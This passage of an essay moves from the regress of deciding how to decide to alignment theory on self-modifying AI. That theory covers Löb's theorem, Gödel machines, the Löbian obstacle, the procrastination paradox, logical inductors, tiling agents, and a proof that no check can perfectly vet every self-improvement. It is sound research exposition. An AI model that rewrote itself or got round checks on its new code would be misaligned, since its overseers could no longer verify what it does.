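The ambulance device suggests a limited reply. Its speed and memory are facts about the machine, and which program is best for it isn't a matter of convention. But someone had to decide to treat the machine as fixed. If the hospital could buy a faster one, someone could reasonably complain that the device ought to use Exact. It is even harder to decide which of a person's limits to treat as fixed, because people can learn new methods, take notes or buy a calculator.

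In *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), Daoust replies to Carr that people who want robust norms can't rely on idealized theories alone, because they need to confirm that the main results still hold in other conditions. The two seem to mean different things by robustness, since Carr wants norms that don't depend on arbitrary choices and Daoust wants results that still hold when the assumptions change. A norm could be robust in Carr's sense and still be a bad guide for anyone who isn't ideal. Carr accepts part of this. She grants that getting closer to the ideal isn't always an improvement, and she wants idealized and non-idealized theories to work together.

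Staffel and Thorstad disagree more directly about what limited agents should aim for. Staffel thinks that being less incoherent generally has some benefit, even for people who will never be fully coherent. Thorstad thinks that becoming more coherent often makes people's judgments worse, and that theories of limited agents should focus more on how those agents reach their conclusions. The two views are compatible to some extent, because Staffel compares credences that a person might have and Thorstad compares methods of arriving at them. For example, the car buyer's method can be the best one available to her even though it gives her inconsistent preferences and consistent ones would be better.

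This inconsistency can cost her money if she keeps trading cars. Suppose she has bought Car C, and a dealer offers to let her swap cars for the difference in price plus a $50 fee. Her method will lead her to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, leaving her with the same car and $150 poorer. If she buys one car every ten years, she can ignore the problem, but if she trades cars for a living, she should take the time to decide what a star is worth.

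## Does deciding how to decide ever come to an end?

Someone who trades cars for a living should spend some time deciding what a safety star is worth, but it isn't obvious how much. Working that out also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. Savage noticed this difficulty when he discussed bets on a remote digit of pi. He asked whether decision theory could allow for the effort of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

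### Two levels in numbers

Suppose a tenant is about to choose between two flats. Another minute of thought has a 20 per cent chance of changing her choice, which would gain her 8 units, and her time is worth 1 unit a minute. The expected net gain is (0.2 × 8) − 1 = 0.6 units, so she should take the minute. But if that calculation took her 45 seconds, it used time worth 0.75 units, which is more than the 0.6 she expected to gain. She would have done better to think about the flats without first calculating whether to.

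The sum might still be worth doing if the result sometimes led her to skip the further minute. Suppose that a further minute has a 20 per cent chance of changing her mind in half of her decisions and a 5 per cent chance in the other half, and that she can't tell which kind she faces without doing the sum. In the second kind, the minute is worth (0.05 × 8) − 1 = −0.6. On average, she gains nothing whether she always takes the minute or never does. If she does the sum and takes the minute only when it is worthwhile, she gains 0.3 on average, before subtracting the time spent on the sum. So she should do the sum only if it takes less than 18 seconds. To find that out, she needs the calculation in this paragraph, which takes longer than 18 seconds.

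In daily life, people stop deciding how to decide at some point. Lin writes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that the hard part is explaining what would make it rational to stop.

The regress is also a problem for explaining people's errors by saying that they use the best procedure their limited resources allow. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks why someone who can't find the best act should be able to find the best procedure. If they choose the procedure imperfectly too, we also have to explain how they decide among ways of choosing a procedure.

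### When do further levels stop mattering?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought a regress like this was fatal to the idea that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it, because the planning would then need intelligent planning of its own. But an infinite sequence isn't always a problem, and Smith asked in *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) whether this one is.

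In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) replies to Ryle with an example from game theory. Players have common knowledge of the rules if everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on forever. Nobody rejects common knowledge because it has infinitely many levels. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if it *converges*, meaning that every level after some point gives the same answer. Whether it converges depends on the case.

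Mongin gives a case where the regress of deciding how to decide doesn't converge, simplified from a model he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. A firm has to decide how much to produce, and the best amount depends on the wage. It pays programmers the same wage to work out the amount, and a rule costs more to run if it distinguishes more cases. Suppose the best output is 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The obvious rule is "make 100 if the wage is low and 60 if it is high". But when the wage is low, the rule "always make 100" leads to the same output and costs less. When the wage is high, "always make 60" has the same advantage. The firm should therefore use each simple rule at its own wage. This policy for choosing rules also distinguishes two cases, so the same argument counts against it at the next level. Mongin proves that, with costs like these, the regress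 never converges unless the best output is the same at every wage.

If the simple rules all cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage whichever level it stops at. Only the rule keeps changing, so the regress doesn't matter to a manager who just wants to know how much to produce. It would matter to her if the cost of programming made it better to settle for a rough figure, because a higher level would then change the output too. Mongin's model allows for this. He also grants that his conclusion depends on the wage affecting costs at every level.

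Mongin argues that some methods of deciding converge, in reply to the objection that every method faces the same regress and so it can't be a special weakness of optimizing. For example, a firm could find the best rule at the first level and then keep it, whatever the higher levels would recommend. He concedes that such a routine might be grossly inefficient. It converges because the firm has decided to ignore the costs at higher levels, so its convergence is little reason to favour it. Mongin claims only to have an argument, not a proof, that optimizing is sometimes irrational.

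### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman takes a more optimistic view. He imagines an agent who can take either $100 or an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so he treats the payoff as uncertain. He can also investigate before choosing, perhaps with a calculator. If he doesn't know whether the calculator can handle the number, he can first find that out, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms.

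Lipman asks whether one could ever finish listing these options. Let *U*(*O*) be everything the agent is uncertain about when his options are *O*, and let *D*(*U*) be all his options when he is uncertain about *U*, including every way of investigating it. A complete list is a *fixed point*, a set *O* for which

*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*)).

With such a set, allowing for the agent's uncertainty about his options doesn't give him any new ones.

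To look for a fixed point, Lipman starts with the acts, adds ways of investigating the acts, then adds ways of investigating those investigations, and so on. Going through every finite level isn't always enough, because a procedure could ask a question from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and never stop. Such a procedure uses questions from every level, so it doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels using *transfinite ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a level after which no new options appear.

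The proof requires a limit on how much the agent can learn from a single computation. Without one, there would be at least as many computations as there are sets of possible states, and a collection always has more subsets than members. No description of the agent's uncertainty about its options could then cover all of them. Lipman's limit can be a very large infinite number, so it isn't very restrictive. Under stricter limits, such as a maximum number of steps and a finite number of possible results for each computation, the finite levels can be enough.

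The theorist works through these levels to describe the agent's situation completely. The agent doesn't have to, and simply picks whatever looks best, which may be to act at once. Lipman thinks we have to assume that the agent picks what looks best, because he can't see what would explain the behaviour of someone who thinks one option is best and picks another. Professor Procrastinate, who would accept a review and then not write it, seems to be a counterexample, but weakness of will is a different problem from the regress, and Lipman's answer to the regress is good. An agent can choose the procedure that looks best to them without being able to find the one that is really best.

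For an agent that wants to know whether it decides well, this doesn't help much. The proof shows that a complete list exists but gives no way of constructing it. It also takes the agent's first impression of how good each option is as given, and that impression may be badly wrong. Lipman gives the example of a player with 45,000 strategies. If the second is always better than the first, she will probably notice, but if the better one is in row 20,000 instead, she may well use the first. She chooses what looks best in both cases, but the order of the list changes what looks best. Lipman also points out that even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

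### Cheap estimates and rules made in advance

People who build or advise limited agents need something more practical. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should choose its own computations by estimating their value. The value of a computation is

(expected utility of the choice after it) − (expected utility of the choice now) − (cost of the computation).

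The tenant's extra minute has a value of 0.6. An exact value would have to account for every computation she might do afterwards, so Russell and Wefald suggested estimating it as if she would act right after this one. She continues as long as some computation has a positive value, then acts.

This shortcut can make her stop too early. Suppose she could phone two of a landlord's former tenants. Each call costs 1 unit and has a 50 per cent chance of producing a bad report, independently of the other. One bad report wouldn't change her mind, but two would, and the change would gain her 16 units. If she makes the second call only when the first report is bad, her plan is worth (0.25 × 16) − 1.5 = 2.5. But the first call can't change her choice by itself, so its value under the shortcut is −1 and she makes neither call.

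The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to make, and it depends on probabilities that must come from elsewhere. Relying on it is reasonable if it is very quick and the probabilities come from long experience of similar problems. But the agent can't establish whether they do by estimating the value of another computation in the same way.

Another approach is to do the thinking in advance. Sunstein, who developed the idea with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, calls a choice of strategy for handling later choices a *second-order decision*. He classifies the strategies by when they require effort:

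| | Little effort at the time | Much effort at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Little effort in advance** | Tossing a coin, taking small steps | Delegating to someone else |
| **Much effort in advance** | Rules, presumptions, routines | Some characters in Henry James novels |

Sunstein recommends firm rules for people who face many similar decisions, and small, reversible steps for people who lack information and fear unexpected harm. Delegation makes sense when someone else has the time and expertise, although it may only move the effort to them.

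If the tenant learned to recognize at a glance which decisions deserved another minute, she would gain 0.3 units each time. That wouldn't justify much research for one choice of flat. But a letting agent who makes a thousand such choices a year could spend nearly 300 units finding a good rule and still come out ahead within the year. Advance planning doesn't remove the regress, since the agent still has to decide how hard to look for a rule. It does make a mistake in that decision matter less, because the effort of looking is spread over so many choices.

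Sunstein aims to minimize the total cost of making decisions and of making mistakes. He warns against simply adding these costs up, because they include things as different as time, boredom and guilt. Anyone comparing them has to decide how much each one matters.

### Unsure which theory is right

Agents with unlimited time can face a similar regress if they don't know which decision theory is correct. MacAskill proposes treating this uncertainty like any other. The agent gives each theory a credence, multiplies it by how strongly the theory favours each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

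In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is 99 per cent accurate, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If a dollar counts equally under both theories, an agent more than about 0.1 per cent confident in EDT should take one box. If the transparent box held $900,000 instead of $1,000, EDT would favour one-boxing by only $80,000 and CDT would favour two-boxing by $900,000. The agent would then need to be about 92 per cent confident in EDT to take one box. This change in the threshold fits the common feeling that the amounts of money should matter, but it depends on a shared scale that neither theory provides.

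The proposal also relies on a rule for weighing the theories, and that rule resembles expected utility theory. Suppose a patient with the same two medicines as before is 90 per cent confident in expected utility theory and 10 per cent confident in maximin. Expected utility theory gives Medicine 1 a score of 5.4 and Medicine 2 a score of 6, while maximin gives them 3 and 0. Weighted by her credences, the scores are 5.16 and 5.40, so she should take Medicine 2. But if maximin is correct, perhaps she should judge each medicine by its worst score instead, which favours Medicine 1. If she is 90 per cent confident in weighing and 10 per cent confident in using the worst score, she can weigh again:

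| Level | Medicine 1, weighted score | Medicine 2, weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 5.40 | **6.00** |
| 2 | 5.16 | **5.40** |
| 3 | **4.94** | 4.86 |
| 4 | **4.75** | 4.37 |
| 20 | **3.32** | 0.81 |

The worst scores remain 3 and 0 at every level, and the weighted scores gradually fall towards them. So the patient eventually settles on maximin's answer, even though she was 90 per cent confident at every level that maximin was wrong.

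Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that such a hierarchy converges under fairly general conditions. The agent has to treat choiceworthiness as a quantity, so that the size of the differences between acts matters as well as their ranking. She also has to accept some other conditions, which are too weak to single out any particular decision theory. If she does both, the hierarchy eventually settles on a precise value for each act in any finite set.

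This answers the worry that she could remain uncertain forever about what to do. It doesn't help an agent whose theories only rank options, and it doesn't guarantee that the hierarchy settles on anything sensible, as the patient's case illustrates. Some philosophers conclude that at least one norm must apply to everyone, whatever they believe about norms. That would stop the regress, but someone with the wrong beliefs about norms might never find out which norm it is.

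### A reward for acting irrationally

An agent that moves up a level examines a choice about how to choose. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) considers what happens if the agent tries to take account of the choice it is currently making.

Mr Z offers Adam two boxes, each containing $10. Adam can take the left-hand box or both. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely and knows to be a perfect reasoner, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Without this promise, Adam should obviously take both boxes, so taking one looks irrational and would get him $110. But if he takes one box in order to get $110, he is acting rationally and doesn't get the bonus. Perhaps taking both is now the irrational choice, which would get him $120. The same argument applies again, so whichever he chooses, he will think he should have chosen the other. Tossing a coin doesn't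 help, because it is a third option that he would also be choosing to get the bonus.

Gaifman's solution is for Adam to ignore the promise and take both boxes. He compares the promise to the sentence "This sentence is false", which he thinks is neither true nor false. But the two differ, because Mr Z can check afterwards whether Adam acted irrationally. If Adam took one box on a whim while believing that two would be better, he would get $110, probably to his surprise. He can't, however, use the bonus as a reason for taking one box.

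The same is true of a bonus for acting rationally. If Mr Z promised Adam $100 for being rational, Adam could take both boxes and expect $120. But suppose the second box was locked and a locksmith wanted $11 to open it. Adam shouldn't pay $11 to get $10, and the bonus can't justify paying, because paying would be irrational and would lose him the $100.

Gaifman concludes that an agent's reasons for choosing an option can refer to the options but not to its own act of choosing. He makes an exception for choices that send a signal to someone else, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that she knows you came. He also allows higher-level norms, so a person could reject a purely mercenary way of choosing as distasteful and choose by another rule. But each norm applies only to levels below its own.

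It follows that an agent shouldn't use a prediction of its present choice as evidence about what to choose. In another of Gaifman's examples, Eve's friend Clive asks her for a loan. By her own estimates, lending has an expected utility of 8.9, compared with 0 for refusing. Cassandra, an expert judge of character, gives probabilities that would make it −3.3, and predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion 80 per cent of the weight, so the expected utility of lending is −0.86 and she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's prediction wrong. If Eve then reduced the weight to 70 per cent, the expected utility would be 0.36 and she should lend. That would prove Cassandra right, so Eve should trust her more and refuse. Under Gaifman's principle, Eve can judge Cassandra by her past record but not by the choice Eve is about to make, so she doesn't revise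 the weight and refuses.

People do seem to predict choices they are still making, as when someone says she will probably accept a job. Gaifman suggests that she is treating the decision as if she had left it to a partner who decides by feel. That is a strained description of someone who is still making up her mind, but his principle doesn't depend on it, because thinking that she will probably accept gives her no reason to accept. A prediction about a later choice can give someone a reason. Professor Procrastinate can decline to review the book because he knows he would never write the review.

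## Can a reasoner prove that its own or its successor's reasoning is sound?

Unlike Professor Procrastinate, who can predict what his later self will do, an agent that hands its work to a more capable successor usually can't foresee all the successor's choices in detail. If it could, it would already be as capable as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the *Vingean principle* in their paper *Vingean Reflection*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes in its announcement *New report* (2015). The agent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, and the best grounds would be a proof that everything the successor proves is true.

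### Proof, consistency and soundness

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a system for reasoning about whole numbers. ZFC, the standard system of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics.

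A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its denial can't both be true. But a consistent system can prove falsehoods, just as coherent credences can be inaccurate.

Mathematicians can give every statement and every proof a code number. The claim that a system proves 0 = 1 then becomes a claim that a certain kind of number exists, which the system itself may be able to prove or refute. Kurt Gödel used this coding to prove his *second incompleteness theorem*, which says that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. An inconsistent system can, since it proves everything, so a system that meets these two conditions and proves its own consistency must be inconsistent.

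In 1955, the mathematician Martin Löb proved a stronger result, now called *Löb's theorem*. If a system proves "if this system proves *P*, then *P* is true" for a particular statement *P*, then the system also proves *P*. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, even though the quoted claim seems harmless.

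*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which *P* is a contradiction. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "this system doesn't prove 0 = 1", which means the system is consistent. So if a system proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

### How Löb's proof works

Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent to

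"If the system proves *L*, then *P*."

The proof also relies on the system's ability to prove facts about its own proofs. Whenever the system proves something, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. It can also prove that this holds in general, and that it can combine a proof of "if *A*, then *B*" with a proof of *A* to get a proof of *B*.

Now suppose that the system trusts itself about *P*, meaning that it proves "if the system proves *P*, then *P*".

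1. Imagine that the system proves *L*.
2. It then proves "if the system proves *L*, then *P*", because that is equivalent to *L*.
3. It also proves "the system proves *L*", because it can prove that it has any proof it has.
4. Combining these, it proves *P*.
5. The system can carry out this reasoning itself. So, without assuming that it really does prove *L*, it proves "if the system proves *L*, then the system proves *P*".
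6. Because it trusts itself about *P*, it can shorten this to "if the system proves *L*, then *P*".
7. But that is equivalent to *L*, so the system really does prove *L*.
8. Steps 2 to 4 now apply without any imagining, and the system proves *P*.

Only step 6 of the proof relies on the assumption that whatever the system proves is true. Without that assumption, the argument would stop harmlessly at step 5.

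Self-reference of this kind can also be useful. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays a version of the prisoners' game in which each player can read the other's code. FairBot stays silent if it can prove that the other player will stay silent, and confesses otherwise. Two copies of FairBot both stay silent, even though each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. To see why, let *P* be the claim that both stay silent. If their shared system proves *P*, each copy will find a proof that the other stays silent, so *P* will be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves *P*.

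The argument assumes that the programs can search without limit. However, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, and two copies of FairBot still cooperate if their search limit is high enough. Löb's theorem can therefore still apply to a reasoner with limited time and memory.

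### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* describes a program, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that improves itself by finding proofs. A *Gödel machine* starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its utility function. The searcher systematically tries out ways of generating proofs. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite would be useful, the machine makes that rewrite. It can change any part of its code, including the searcher.

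A rewrite counts as useful only if it has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Suppose the machine would get 100 units if it never changed, and 110 if it deleted the searcher to free some memory. If a longer search would lead to a different rewrite worth 120, deleting the searcher now isn't useful. Schmidhuber calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal" because the machine must first prove that searching further wouldn't have higher expected utility.

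This optimality is relative to the machine's own axioms and utility function. If an axiom overstates the hardware's memory, the machine may validly prove that a new program is better, have no reason to doubt the proof, and then crash when it runs the program.

Incompleteness causes the opposite problem. A rewrite can be useful even if the machine cannot prove this from its axioms, and the machine never makes such a rewrite. According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, "humans will not find one either". This is plausible only for people who insist on proof and accept no axioms except the machine's. An engineer could adopt another axiom, or install a new program because it had worked well in a thousand trials.

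### The Löbian obstacle

Such a machine would find it hard to prove that rewriting itself into a better version is useful. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The problem doesn't arise for AIXI, which assumes that it will go on maximizing expected utility. But an agent that can rewrite its own code has to treat its future versions as part of the world and work out what they will do.

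*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the obstacle with a simple model. An agent departs from its default action only if it has a proof that the alternative has at least as much expected utility. Suppose the ambulance device likewise gives every patient a standard treatment unless it can prove that another is at least as good. An engineer now offers it a new program that uses the same rule and axioms but finds proofs faster.

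The engineer has a good argument for the new program. The program will give each patient either the standard treatment or one it has proved to be at least as good, and everything it proves is true. So no patient can expect to do worse than with the standard treatment.

The device will install the new program only if it can prove this conclusion itself. It can establish the first step by inspecting the code. For the second, it needs to prove, for every treatment, that if the new program proves the treatment is at least as good as the standard one, then it is. But the new program uses the device's own axioms, so by Löb's theorem the device can prove this if-then statement about a given treatment only if it can already prove that the treatment is at least as good as the standard one. It would therefore have to prove that every treatment, including harmful ones, is at least as good as the standard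 one.

The device could still check any particular proof the new program gave it. But it has to decide whether to install the program before anyone has found those proofs, and it can approve them all in advance only by a general argument.

Refusing every rewrite doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as a rewrite into an identical program. A Gödel machine can make a rewrite only if it proves that the rewrite is better than staying the same. But it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could later prove anything, and an unsound proof might happen to lead it to adopt the best program there is. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

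### Trust that runs out

The engineer's argument works if the device has stronger axioms than the new program. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be ZFC plus axioms to the effect that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ extend *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. A device that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites, the device is using *T*₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

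Starting at *T*₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but each successor would still have weaker axioms than the version that approved it. This is a poor way to build more capable agents, since later versions may be unable to prove things that earlier ones could.

An endless chain of systems, each proving that the next is sound, would solve this problem, but if the systems all extend Peano arithmetic, none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that such systems have only *nonstandard models*. A model is a collection of objects for which all of a system's axioms are true. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains the ordinary whole numbers and also extra "numbers" that are larger than all of them. One of the systems might therefore prove that an agent will press a button after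 some number of steps, although the agent doesn't press it after any ordinary number of steps.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent could end up in this position by trusting itself too much. The agent wants to make sure someone presses a button, but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It also has an axiom that lets it trust whatever its later self proves.

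The agent argues that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is fine. It concludes that the button will eventually get pressed in both cases, so it is fine to wait now. It waits, repeats the argument at every later step, and never presses the button.

This is the *procrastination paradox*. At each step, the agent's confidence that the button will be pressed depends only on its confidence at the next step. Unlike Professor Procrastinate, the agent isn't weak-willed, and it would press the button at once if it saw any need to.

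An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button, so it presses the button if that is its default action. The same lack of self-trust that stops the ambulance device from installing a harmless upgrade protects this agent from a disastrous mistake. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to repair the system, because the strongest patches make it inconsistent and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

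Fallenstein found a partial solution, in which an agent trusts its successors about some claims but not others. There is an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that if the next system proves that something checkable holds at every step, then it does. "The device never gives a lethal dose" is a claim of this kind, because if it is false, anyone who checks the step at which the device gives a lethal dose can see that. "Someone will press the button eventually" is not, because no amount of waiting could prove it false. An agent using these systems can approve any number of rewrites. The theorem about nonstandard models doesn't apply, since none of the systems proves that everything the next one proves is true.

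An agent also needs to compare the expected utility of different plans, and it can turn these comparisons into claims of the right form if it discounts the future. Suppose the utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three steps, later steps can add at most 1/8 in total. If Plan A's total is 0.5 by then, its final total can't exceed 0.625. If Plan B's total is already 0.7, those three steps are enough to show that the claim that Plan A is at least as good is false. Any false claim of this kind can be refuted after finitely many steps, so the agent can trust a successor's proof of such a claim.

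Discounting helps with the button too. If the agent doesn't discount, pressing the button after a billion steps is worth as much as pressing it now, while never pressing it is worth nothing. With discounting, delay makes pressing the button less valuable, and a very long delay is almost as bad as never pressing it. A contributor to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an online discussion, thinks that discounting would probably make it possible to prove that the agent acts optimally. Discounting also implies that a wonderful civilization that lasted a sufficiently long but finite time and then died would be almost as good as one that lasted forever, and the contributor asks whether people would accept this.

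### Prices instead of proofs

Fallenstein and Soares concede in *Vingean Reflection* that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. A person who hires an accountant is satisfied with being fairly sure that the accounts will be right. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that an agent might be able to trust itself if it didn't require certainty. But Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that replaced proofs with probabilities, and it still suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

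An agent that uses probabilities in this way needs to assign them to mathematical claims it hasn't yet settled, including claims about its own future conclusions. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that does this, called a *logical inductor*. Each day, it assigns new probabilities and revises earlier ones, while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the program assigns a claim a probability of 0.3, traders can buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents. The traders are also computer programs. Roughly, a program is a logical inductor if no efficient trader that limits its possible losses can make unlimited profits. "Efficient" means that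 the trader's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Suppose each day the market offers shares in the claim that some remote digit of pi is a 7, and nobody can calculate the digit until much later. If the price is always 30 cents and about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share a day makes an average of 20 cents on each, and the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices have to approach 10 cents unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

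To set its prices, the program works out how a growing collection of traders would respond to each possible set of prices. It then looks for prices at which the traders together would have almost nothing to gain. For instance, a trader who would buy shares at 5 cents and sell them at 30 would do neither at some price in between.

The market can even price claims about its own prices. Suppose that each day it offers shares in a new claim: "Today's price for this claim is below 50 cents." If the price were 30 cents every day, every claim would be true and buyers would make 70 cents a share. At 70 cents, every claim would be false and sellers would make the same profit. The price can't settle at either level, so it approaches 50 cents, which means the program gives roughly even odds that the price is below 50 cents.

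*Logical Induction* also shows that these programs learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. Roughly, on the supposition that its later price for a claim will be above 90 cents, a logical inductor's present price should be at least about 90 cents. This is an approximate form of the reflection principle. Suppose instead that the program kept selling bets on such claims for 80 cents, with a refund whenever the later price was 90 cents or less. A trader could buy these bets and resell them at the later price, making more than 10 cents on each one that wasn't refunded. A program that allowed this without end wouldn't be a logical inductor.

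However, a logical inductor only has to prevent unlimited profits, so it could lose a million dollars to a trader through its mistakes and still meet the criterion if the trader made nothing more. If someone replaced its prices for the first million days with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an infinite profit in a million days. Demski and colleagues likewise say that its early beliefs "can be almost anything". The criterion sets no date by which the errors must be small, so we can't conclude from a program's being a logical inductor that it trusts its later beliefs today, or that its beliefs will be any good tomorrow.

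### Reflective oracles

Logical inductors can form only approximate beliefs about reasoners like themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) examines what agents would need to form exact ones. An ordinary program can't always predict another that is just as powerful, because the other could work out the prediction and do the opposite. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can consult that same oracle.

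Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either answer would be wrong. The reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The program then has a 50 per cent chance of outputting 1, so neither answer is more accurate. With such an oracle, agents that follow CDT can treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment.

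According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a computer can approximate some reflective oracles with a series of guesses that eventually stops changing, but there is no general method for telling when a guess is final. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to justify the critical assumption that all the agents use the same oracle. An agent that relies on an oracle's answers about its successor has to take that assumption on trust.

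### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues approach self-trust through an agent's motives, and say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent doesn't want to change them. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't tile, because an agent that follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would want to become a one-boxer.

Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for versions of *updateless decision theory*, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed. Like Meacham's cohesive decision theory, it requires an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, judging by its prior. In one version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every possible situation. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that leads to the same behaviour without a rewrite. If the results depend only on behaviour, the second plan is just as good,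 so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen everything doesn't have to trust any later decisions.

A more realistic version, which chooses one action at a time and is unsure what it will do in other situations, can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is green is less than one third, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. It might then press red both times, although it would have done better to rewrite itself as an agent that always presses green.

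A tiling theorem for this version has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues' first theorem does so with what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that [the agent] believes its own decisions are good". In their main theorem, which improves on this, the agent knows which rule it will follow later but not which actions the rule will select, as the Vingean principle requires. They prove that the agent does not strictly prefer any rewrite, provided that each rewrite changes only one later choice and some other conditions hold.

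One of these conditions is very strong, because it requires the agent to value its best later action at least as highly as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the condition. If the agent slightly undervalues its later choices, it may prefer a rewrite, but only by that same small amount. The agent would still need to learn to shrink this error.

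A logical inductor, which is designed to reason about itself with limited resources, could supply these estimates, but its earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. This is a problem for an updateless agent, which acts on commitments that look good by its earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might solve this, but haven't proved that they do.

### What a check can guarantee

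Instead of relying on self-trust, an engineer could check each new program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no check can work on every possible program, always finish, and accept every improvement while rejecting everything else. Suppose the ambulance device had such a check. Someone could write a new program that ran a copy of the check on itself, then gave patients a useless treatment if the check accepted it and an excellent treatment if the check rejected it. Accepting the program would leave patients worse off, and rejecting it would miss an improvement. The paper also proves that a check that tosses coins and is right at least two thirds of the time for every program is impossible.

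They acknowledge that the basic result is close to a classical theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice. The result still allows a sensible compromise, in which a check never accepts a bad program but may reject some good ones. The Gödel machine makes this compromise, provided that its axioms are true.

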